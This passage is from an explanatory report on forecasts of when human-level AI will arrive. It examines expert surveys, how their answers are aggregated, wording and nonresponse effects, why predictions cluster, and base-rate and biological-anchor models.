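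### From the late band to the early one

The following table sets the surveys against the boundary at 2042. The last column gives the rough chance of arrival by that year, on the assumption that the probability grows evenly between the stated points:

| Survey | Respondents | Test | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance by 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 from four groups | Most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 52% |
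| 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | Every task | 2025 | 2061 | – | 29% |
| 2017 | 200 AI authors | Most professions | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 21% |
| 2017 | 101 robotics specialists | Most professions | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 21% |
| 2017 | 548 website readers | Most professions | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 56% |
| 2019 | 296 machine-learning authors | Over 90% of paid tasks | – | 2060 | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 machine-learning authors | Every task | 2029 | 2060 | – | 27% |
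| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | Every task | 2027 | 2047 | – | 40% |
| 2024 | 1,580 AI authors | Every task | – | 2042 | – | 50% |

In the survey Kilian and colleagues ran in 2022, AI researchers' median forecast was close to the upper boundary, 2062, and the late band was the most likely of the three, with nearly half of the probability. The 2023 median, 2047, fell in the early part of the middle band. By the end of 2024, the median had reached the lower boundary, 2042. The early band then had half of the probability, up from a little over a quarter about two and a half years earlier, and the rest was divided between the middle and late bands.

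In spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a median of 2050 for a version of AGI that excludes all physical work. This is later than the date for AI Impacts' HLMI, even though the LEAP definition is easier to meet and the panel had seen another year of progress.

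## How do thousands of answers become one year?

Grace and colleagues calculated the year 2047 in three steps from the answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so no respondent had to name that year.

First, each respondent matched three dates with three probabilities. A random half received *fixed-probability* questions, which ask in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half received *fixed-year* questions, which ask how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last figure is 50 years. The discrepancy began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it for consistency.)

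Second, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times, to each person's three points. Its cumulative curve rises smoothly from zero on the day of the survey towards 100%. Two numbers, the shape and the scale, determine its form. With a shape of 2 and a scale of *s*, for example, the chance that HLMI has arrived after *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/*s*)e^(−*t*/*s*). The researchers chose the shape and scale that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's probabilities.

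Third, they averaged the curves by taking the mean of all the individual probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

Before combining the answers, the researchers entered "never" as 100 million years. Out of 17,793 sets of answers about all the milestones, they removed 555 in which the probability fell over time. They removed another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those people had probably divided 100% among the three dates instead of answering the question asked.

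### Three invented respondents

Suppose only three people answer. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 5 and 90% within 12. Ben's answers are 13, 40 and 93 years, and Chloe's are 15, 48 and 111. Gamma curves with a shape of 2 fit all three people almost exactly, and give these probabilities:

| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2% | 1% | 18% |
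| 10 | 85% | 7% | 5% | 32% |
| 25 | 100% | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 41% | 64% |
| 80 | 100% | 85% | 77% | 87% |

The average reaches 50% after 25 years, while Ben, the median respondent, says 40 years. The average is so much earlier because Ana is almost certain by year 25. Her answer contributes 33 of the 50 percentage points, so Ben and Chloe only have to contribute the other 17.

Now suppose Chloe changes her answer to "never". The average then takes 40 years to reach 50%, 15 years longer than before, and levels off at about 67%. The median stays at 40 years because Ben is still the median respondent and his answer hasn't changed.

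The real answers show the same effect on a smaller scale. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, lists the 2023 responses before any curve-fitting. In the fixed-probability group, the median answer for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving was 20 years, while the averaged curves reach 50% after 17 years. In the fixed-year group, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the averaged curves reach 50% after 34.

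Neither method is clearly right. Averaging probabilities takes everyone into account to some degree, but the result barely changes when a doubtful person becomes extremely doubtful. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, although the first forecaster's probability is ten times lower. Averaging the odds geometrically would solve this, giving 3.2% and 1.0%, but it doesn't work when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents did. Averaging the years doesn't give a usable answer either. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was 784,000 years, because a few people said "never".

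The gamma curve fits some individual answers poorly, but the choice of curve hardly affects the combined forecast. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points in a respondent's answer. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He blames the use of squared gaps, which treats an error of five percentage points the same at 50% as at 99%, even though it means far more at 99%. When he refitted the answers with a proprietary type of curve that passes through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

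### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The choice between the two kinds of question has a much larger effect. In 2023, the 875 people given fixed probabilities collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040. The 837 people given fixed years collectively gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, or by 2057. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the gap comes from the questions rather than from who answered them.

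Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, and it also appears in forecasts of much narrower milestones. When asked about 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by then. When asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues say they do not know which kind of question produces more accurate forecasts. They weight the two equally, so 2047 is a compromise between two similar groups of researchers whose dates were 17 years apart.

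### Tasks and occupations

The largest effect of wording comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or at about the same time. Respondents have put it decades later in every survey:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
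|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations but do not settle on one. The first is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents may have allowed for wars and other disasters when forecasting FAOL. This can't be the whole explanation. Among people who answered fixed-year questions, the average chance was 55% for HLMI within 40 years and 25% for FAOL within 50. If the assumption accounted for all of that difference, respondents would have to think a disaster will probably derail AI research in the next half-century.

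The order of the questions may also explain the later date for FAOL. Respondents first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common type of job they named was "computer and mathematical", which includes their own. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. If so, the later date may be the more carefully considered one.

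Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or confused feasibility with adoption. The researchers mention both possibilities based on their experience testing the questions. According to Portfolio, they still could not explain the gap when they published the 2024 results.

A separate calculation gives some support to the earlier date. The researchers asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area, such as speech recognition or reinforcement learning, and nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

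### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers, giving each wording equal weight. He also takes the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. His forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations is considerably later than the published one for HLMI:

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
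|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.) The combined forecast reaches 50% later than the HLMI forecast but reaches 80% slightly earlier. This is partly because a median curve doesn't reflect the minority who expect automation very late or never, while their answers lower an average for centuries.

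The year 2073 is much less certain than it looks. Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean. He chose the median largely for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He advises against reducing the survey to a single year, and prefers to say that automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

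Adamczewski is most confident about changing the graphs to show how much individuals disagree. The published graphs had a narrow band around the average curve, which shows how precisely the researchers know the average, though a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the entire graph. Adamczewski shows the middle half of responses instead. For automation by 2048, it runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, and for 2103, from 25% to 100%.

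One large group of researchers considers full automation of labor (FAOL) almost certain by 2100, while another gives it almost no chance. An average of 50% would match the views of hardly anyone in either group.

Adamczewski combines the questions partly because of how the results are reported. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 preprint. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but the imbalance fits the way people usually quote the survey, so most readers see only the earlier date. He argues that a single headline date will spread whatever the researchers do, so it should at least reflect both questions.

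The argument is right that quoting 2047 alone leaves out half of the evidence, but its solution is weaker. If one of the two questions misled people, including its answers makes the forecast worse, and nobody knows which question that would be. Giving the two questions equal weight is also a choice, since more than twice as many people answered about HLMI (1,714) as about FAOL (774). Grace and colleagues still reported the two dates separately in the 2025 journal version of their paper.

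### The people who did not answer

No calculation can recover the views of people who never replied, and 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't reply. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. The comment was about risk, but the same could apply to dates if unconcerned researchers also tend to expect HLMI later.

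Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with HLMI forecasts, which is reassuring, but some comparisons were small. The citation comparison, for example, had about 55 people in each of four groups, so it could have missed a difference of several years.

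About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Any serious bias must therefore come from the decision to take part.

AI Impacts points out in its *FAQ* that large surveys often have low response rates. One analysis suggests that about 10% is normal with more than 20,000 invitations, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. These comparisons show that the survey was well run by the standards of its kind, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so non-respondents may not agree with respondents.

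The *FAQ* has a better test for answers about human extinction. People who had given little or no thought to the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same median risk as the whole group, 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject could not have produced that result. AI Impacts does not report the same test for the date of HLMI. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents give different answers, but AI Impacts has not yet tried this. In 2024, it asked non-respondents why they had declined, and 12 replied.

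Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could happen partly because optimists are more likely to go into AI. Comparing respondents with other AI researchers would not reveal that selection effect, and even a 100% response rate would not remove it.

### Do these surveys measure anything?

If researchers' forecasts depend so heavily on wording, they may have no real opinion about the date and make one up to fit the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an online post, cites an extreme example of this effect from a 2023 study. People asked for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100 gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and included examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median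 was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

That example doesn't easily apply to the dates AI researchers give, because the respondents were members of the public with college degrees and the question asked for a probability that might be very small, which people find especially hard to express. AI Impacts also says it knows of only one case where the effect appeared. But the survey itself supports the objection without this example, since its forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart.

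The average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate if people's errors point in different directions and cancel out. Averaging does not remove the effect of a question's wording, which moves most people's answers in the same direction. A larger sample only makes the biased average more precise.

Changes over time can be informative even if the dates themselves are not. AI Impacts asks almost identical questions each time, so any bias from the wording should be similar in each survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL became much earlier. Even the 2023 fixed-year forecast for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years, so researchers had clearly changed their minds about something. The evidence from before 2022 is less consistent. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier while the FAOL forecast moved 26 years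 later, though only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016.

Grace makes a more practical argument in the *FAQ*. Anyone who decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks guesses from many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also accepts that the forecasts are rough and that people should not rely much on the exact numbers.

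The surveys measure which way opinion is moving and how widely it is spread, but they are poor at fixing a date to within a decade or two, which is the precision the three bands require.

### How far method alone moves the date

All of the following dates come from the same 2023 survey:

| Question | Method | Year of 50% chance | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | Averaged curves | 2040 | Early |
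| HLMI, fixed probabilities | Median answer | 2043 | Middle |
| HLMI, both kinds of question | Averaged curves | 2047 | Middle |
| HLMI, fixed years | Averaged curves | 2057 | Middle |
| HLMI, fixed years | Median answer | About 2063 | Late |
| HLMI and FAOL combined | Median curve | 2073 | Late |
| FAOL, both kinds of question | Averaged curves | 2116 | Late |

The dates for HLMI alone span 23 years, more than the 20-year middle band, and they fall in all three bands. Including FAOL extends the span to 76 years. The much-discussed drop in the headline date between 2022 and 2023 was smaller, at 13 years.

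## Why do the estimates bunch together?

A survey's method alone can shift its date by decades, yet the large surveys of researchers from 2016 to 2022 all gave medians in the early 2060s. Many individuals who make public predictions place human-level AI about two decades ahead, whatever the current year. This agreement would make the estimates more credible if it came from evidence about AI, but it could also come from habit, wishful thinking, questionnaire design or copying.

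### Fifteen to twenty-five years ahead

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected them from the literature. Of these, 95 gave or implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so the sample is a small part of what exists.

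Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). A cynical explanation is that a date 20 years away is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too distant for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. They were more troubled that expert and non-expert predictions looked almost identical, which suggested that both groups were guessing in the same way.

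The comparison between the two groups rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about method, where "expert authority" meant that a prediction relied on expert judgment without further reasons. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. The two authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field:

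| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The habit is much stronger among AGI researchers and futurists than among other AI researchers. It also looks weaker overall than in the original study, because a 15-year window now contains about the same share of predictions as the original ten-year window did. The groups are very small, so none of these percentages is reliable.

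Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, a third of predictors say that AI is 10 years away, a third say 20 and a third say 30. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, but only the shortest ones from 2000 have. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. So if predictors' habits never change, failed predictions should look shorter than the full set, and if the two look the same, habits probably did change.

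Comparing old and new predictions avoids this problem. AI Impacts found that people before and after 2000 predicted that AI was a similar number of years away. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, which is too short a period to show a lasting habit.

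### Within the predictor's lifetime

In 2007, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive at the end of their own lives. He named this the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Maes's informal survey of people who had predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers. Nobody kept the data, but according to a second-hand account, each person's date matched the year they would turn 70.

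The law does not seem to hold for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, an earlier post about the same collection, includes a simpler count by Sotala, which assumes that people live to 80. In that count, 31 predictions had AI arriving during the predictor's lifetime and 34 did not.

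If people predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would place it about 50 years ahead and a 70-year-old about ten. Age would have a strong negative correlation with the predicted number of years until AI. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero. In the 2016 survey, researchers' seniority also made no clear difference to their dates.

The law may still apply to mind uploading, which, unlike human-level AI, could directly save someone from death. The tests also don't rule out other kinds of wishful thinking. For example, people who expect AI to be good for humanity might also expect it sooner.

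### Who makes the predictions

Some of the bunching comes from whose predictions are in the collection. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version that leaves out survey results, duplicates, predictions the same person repeated within ten years, and data gathered in a biased way. It also adds a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. Many were vague, so AI Impacts recorded the latest year when each prediction implied that AI was still unlikely to exist, and the earliest year when it implied that AI was likely to exist. The medians were 2033 and 2037, both in the early band.

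For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, so the overall result depends heavily on the proportion of each group. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, found that about 70% of the individual predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Agreement among members of a close-knit circle is weak evidence that other people agree with them.

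Predictions that AI will arrive soon are also more likely to reach the public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons, including that people who expect AI soon are more worried about it, so they write about it more. A book's subject can also favour early dates. Suppose ten authors each expect AI in a different decade of this century, and all write books about life in 2050. Only the five who expect AI before 2050 will mention it, so a reader collecting predictions will find five early dates and no late ones. Some sceptics are missing from the data entirely. Armstrong notes that in the early days of computing, many people said AI was impossible, which gave him no date to plot.

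AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that these biases shift the median earlier by less than a decade. The biases can help explain why public predictions are early, but not why the surveys agreed on roughly 2060. A simpler explanation for much of that agreement is that the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys all recruited authors from the same two machine-learning conferences and asked them similar questions.

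### Round numbers and earlier results

Respondents may take the dates in a questionnaire as a hint about which answers are reasonable. In 2016, AI Impacts' fixed-year questions used periods of 10, 25 and 50 years. By 2023, the periods were usually 10, 20 and 50 years, with 40 instead of 50 for HLMI. The scenario study's boundaries are also round numbers, 20 and 40 years from 2022.

The answer options in a question can also make estimates bunch together. The original MIRI collection contained several estimates of exactly 70 years from people who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction and ignored the other answers.

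But people also choose round numbers on their own. In 2023, respondents who had to supply the years themselves gave a median of exactly 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. Muehlhauser suggests that when people have no idea how long a technology will take, ten years feels like the earliest reasonable answer and more than 50 feels overconfident. If he is right, uninformed guesses would mostly fall between 10 and 50 years.

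Round numbers can't explain the recent changes. AI Impacts counts its periods from the date of each survey, so respondents who strongly favored round numbers would give the same number of years until HLMI each time. Instead, the predicted wait fell by 14 years between 2022 and 2023, although the questions were almost identical.

Respondents may also remember earlier results and repeat them. In a 2024 review of forecasts, the research group Convergence Analysis warned of information cascades, in which people partly adopt one another's views and each new forecast then looks like independent evidence. Some forecasters try to prevent this. One commenter on the online post *Broad timelines* said they usually leave most of the influence of other people's opinions out of the probabilities they give, to avoid "deference cascades". Including that influence would make the commenter's median somewhat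 later.

The surveys show little sign that respondents relied heavily on earlier results. After Müller and Bostrom published their median of 2040, Walsh put the same question to other experts, who gave a date about two decades later. In 2023, researchers' estimate differed by 13 years from the result AI Impacts had published the year before. A weaker influence is still possible. A survey could detect it by showing half of its respondents an earlier result and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

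### Shared inputs

Forecasters who work separately may still rely on the same evidence. In 2016, Muehlhauser noticed that expert opinion agreed closely with simple projections of when computers would match the processing power of the brain. He doubted that the two were independent, because Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made such projections famous, and these projections had probably influenced many experts.

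The same problem affects more detailed models. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, which put AGI in the 2050s, and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both assumed that effective compute (the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Because both models relied on the same wrong growth rate, any agreement between them was not evidence that the rate was right.

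Five forecasts based on the same trend are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, although sharing a trend is not in itself a bias, since good forecasters should all use a reliable one. Computing trends probably matter less in the surveys of researchers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Cheaper computing came out as the most important, but respondents thought all five had mattered, including funding, data and better algorithms.

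Many dates may not depend on explicit inputs at all. Muehlhauser sometimes changed people's minds about one part of their reasoning, such as how to extrapolate past progress, but this rarely changed their overall estimate. He suspected the same might be true of his own forecasts.

### Is AI always 20 years away?

If AI were always 20 years away, the gap between a survey and its median year would stay the same. The following table gives that gap for the main surveys:

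| Survey | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | 2022 | 50 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016, AI Impacts | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024, AI Impacts | 2042 | 18 |
| 2026, LEAP experts | 2050 | 24 |

(Michie's figure comes from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. It is rough, because his respondents do not seem to have had any options between 20 and 50 years.)

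A constant *distance* means the predicted date moves one year later every year. This may be a sign that people are guessing out of habit, but it can also be reasonable. Suppose HLMI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. The median is then about 23 years away, and if HLMI has not arrived after a decade, the median will still be about 23 years away.

If the forecast *date* stays constant, the wait shrinks by one year every year. Keeping the date constant requires some evidence that HLMI will arrive slightly sooner than previously expected, because each year without HLMI rules out some of the earliest possible dates, which should make the median a little later. By 2022, this effect alone would have moved the 2016 median from 2061 to about 2064.

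When the predicted date moves earlier from one year to the next, the expected wait shrinks by more than a year. Forecasters then expect faster progress than they did before.

The four AI Impacts surveys are the best test of the saying because they share a definition. The date they forecast was nearly constant from 2016 to 2022, then moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years. The wait until that date was never constant, and it was close to 20 years only as it fell past that number. The longer record doesn't support the saying either. The wait was 50 years in 1972, about 27 in 2012–13 and 45 in 2016, and these differences probably reflect who answered more than any change in AI.

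The saying fits public predictions better. Muehlhauser judged by eye, from a chart that combined them with survey results, that the median date had moved about a year later each year. Platt's law, a similar saying, is that strong AI is always 30 years away. Convergence Analysis found that over a third of the median forecasts it reviewed were 20 to 40 years ahead. But most of those forecasts were only a few years old, so they can't show that the distance has stayed the same for decades.

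The LEAP panel's median is 24 years ahead, the same as in the 2023 survey. This match does not show that the distance has stopped shrinking, because the panel has different members and an easier test, and its median covers only cases in which AGI arrives by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the typical expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 75% chance of arriving by 2065. Including the other 20% of cases would put the overall median at roughly 2058, or 32 years ahead.

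### Similar medians, different people

Surveys can have the same median even when the people in them disagree. If three forecasters say 2049, 2050 and 2051, their median is 2050. It is also 2050 if they say 2030, 2050 and 2110, with one date in each of the three bands.

The real data look much more like the second case. Among the highly cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, but the mean was 2072 and the standard deviation was 110 years. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, gaps of 50 years between expert predictions were common. In the 2016 survey, the predicted wait was 45 years overall, but 30 years among researchers educated in Asia and 74 years among those educated in North America.

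Individuals are also uncertain about their own forecasts. The typical LEAP expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2065, even assuming it arrives this century. If everyone on a panel gave this forecast, their medians would be identical, but each would still consider all three bands possible.

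## How do models based on trends and base rates produce a date?

A modeler has to write down every input, whereas a survey respondent can name a year without explaining it. A reader can therefore change one number in the model and see how far the date moves.

The best-known models start from how long hard research projects usually take, how much computing power advanced AI might need, or how quickly AI's measured abilities are growing. Each model predicts when its own milestone will be reached, and none uses Grace and colleagues' strict definition of HLMI, which includes all physical work.

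### Base rates

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) tries to calculate when someone should expect AGI if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and had learned each year only how much effort went into the field and that AGI had still not arrived. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

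The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for problems like this. If something has failed *n* times and never succeeded, the chance that it succeeds next time is 1/(*n* + 2). For AGI the rule starts far too high, with a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson kept its structure but replaced the initial 1/2 with a much lower chance, 1/*N*. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then:

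1/(*N* + *n*)

The chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is:

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

The second formula follows from the first. The chance of failing next year is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of failing again the year after is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1). Multiplying these fractions over *m* years cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves the chance of failing every year. Subtracting this chance from 1 gives the chance of success.

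Davidson's central value for *N* is 300. By the end of 2026, 70 years of research have failed to produce AGI, so the chance that AGI arrives in 2027 is 1/370, or about 0.3%. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2042 is 16/385, about 4%, and by the end of 2062 it is 36/405, about 9%. The other 91% falls after 2062, and the median year is 2395.

Seventy years of failure have lowered the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from not having it yet. The result therefore depends mostly on *N*. A starting chance of 1/100 gives about 9% by 2042 and 18% by 2062, and a starting chance of 1/1,000 gives 1.5% and 3%.

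Davidson chose 300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to achieve. He listed 11 major advances that scientific fields had pursued, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes is biased, so he lowered the implied chance to 25% in a century, which corresponds to 1/300 in the first year. Well-known mathematical conjectures were solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Technologies that transform work and society have been rare enough to suggest less than 1 in 130. He called all these arguments weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

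### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one attempt is crude, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. A second version of the model instead counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one attempt. Davidson set the chance per attempt so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would give the same results as in the calendar-year version. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research was growing by about 11% a year.

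At that rate, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many attempts as a year in a typical field (ln 1.11 divided by ln 1.043). The 70 failed years then count as 174, and the 16 years to the end of 2042 count as 40. The formula then gives 40/513, or about 8% by 2042. The same calculation gives 16% by 2062. Faster growth increases the number of past failures, which lowers the probability, but it also increases the number of future attempts, which raises the probability by more.

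The third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to train a single system. That amount has grown much faster than the number of researchers. The price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. He assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion by then.

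These are his estimates, made in 2021, of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Part of the increase in the last row comes from Davidson's separate choice, in that version, to give half the weight to counting attempts only from when computers became powerful enough to compare with a brain. This removes most of the past failures.

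His overall estimate of the probability of AGI, which combines the versions of the model and allows for AGI being impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Even with the faster-growing inputs, most of the model's probability falls in the late band.

The obvious objection is that the model doesn't account for how capable AI already is. Its forecast in 2026 would be the same if the best AI system were still a chess program. Davidson lists this among the model's weaknesses and replies that the result is a starting point, to be combined with other evidence. As an invented example, suppose today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist if AGI arrives by 2042 as if it doesn't. The 4% then becomes about 30%, and the researcher-based 8% becomes about 45%. This defence works, but the whole disagreement is then about how large that factor should be, which the model can't determine.

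A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objected that a "first trial" for AGI has no sensible probability. Davidson decides how likely success should be over several decades and works backwards to that probability, so it makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He also tried a version in which researchers must complete ten steps in order. The annual probability of success started much lower in this version, but after about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

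### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's model treats computing power as the main obstacle to transformative AI (TAI). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train TAI and when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that this approach has the advantage of replacing a vague question about intelligence with a measurable quantity.

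That quantity is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, in a training run. Nobody knows how many TAI needs, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. One is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. At the other extreme is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP. Her other comparisons fall mostly between these two and are based on how training requirements grow with the size of a neural network.

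The highest of these figures is 10^17 times the lowest. Cotra gave each hypothesis a weight and combined them into a probability distribution, which gives the chance that a given amount of computation would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. The hypotheses shared 90% of the weight, and she kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

The next step is to forecast how much computation will be affordable each year. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes how this depends on the price of hardware, how much developers are willing to spend and how efficient algorithms become. Multiplying spending by operations per dollar gives the physical computation in the largest training run. Multiplying that by the gains from better algorithms gives effective compute, which is the number of operations that would be needed to get the same result with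 2020 algorithms.

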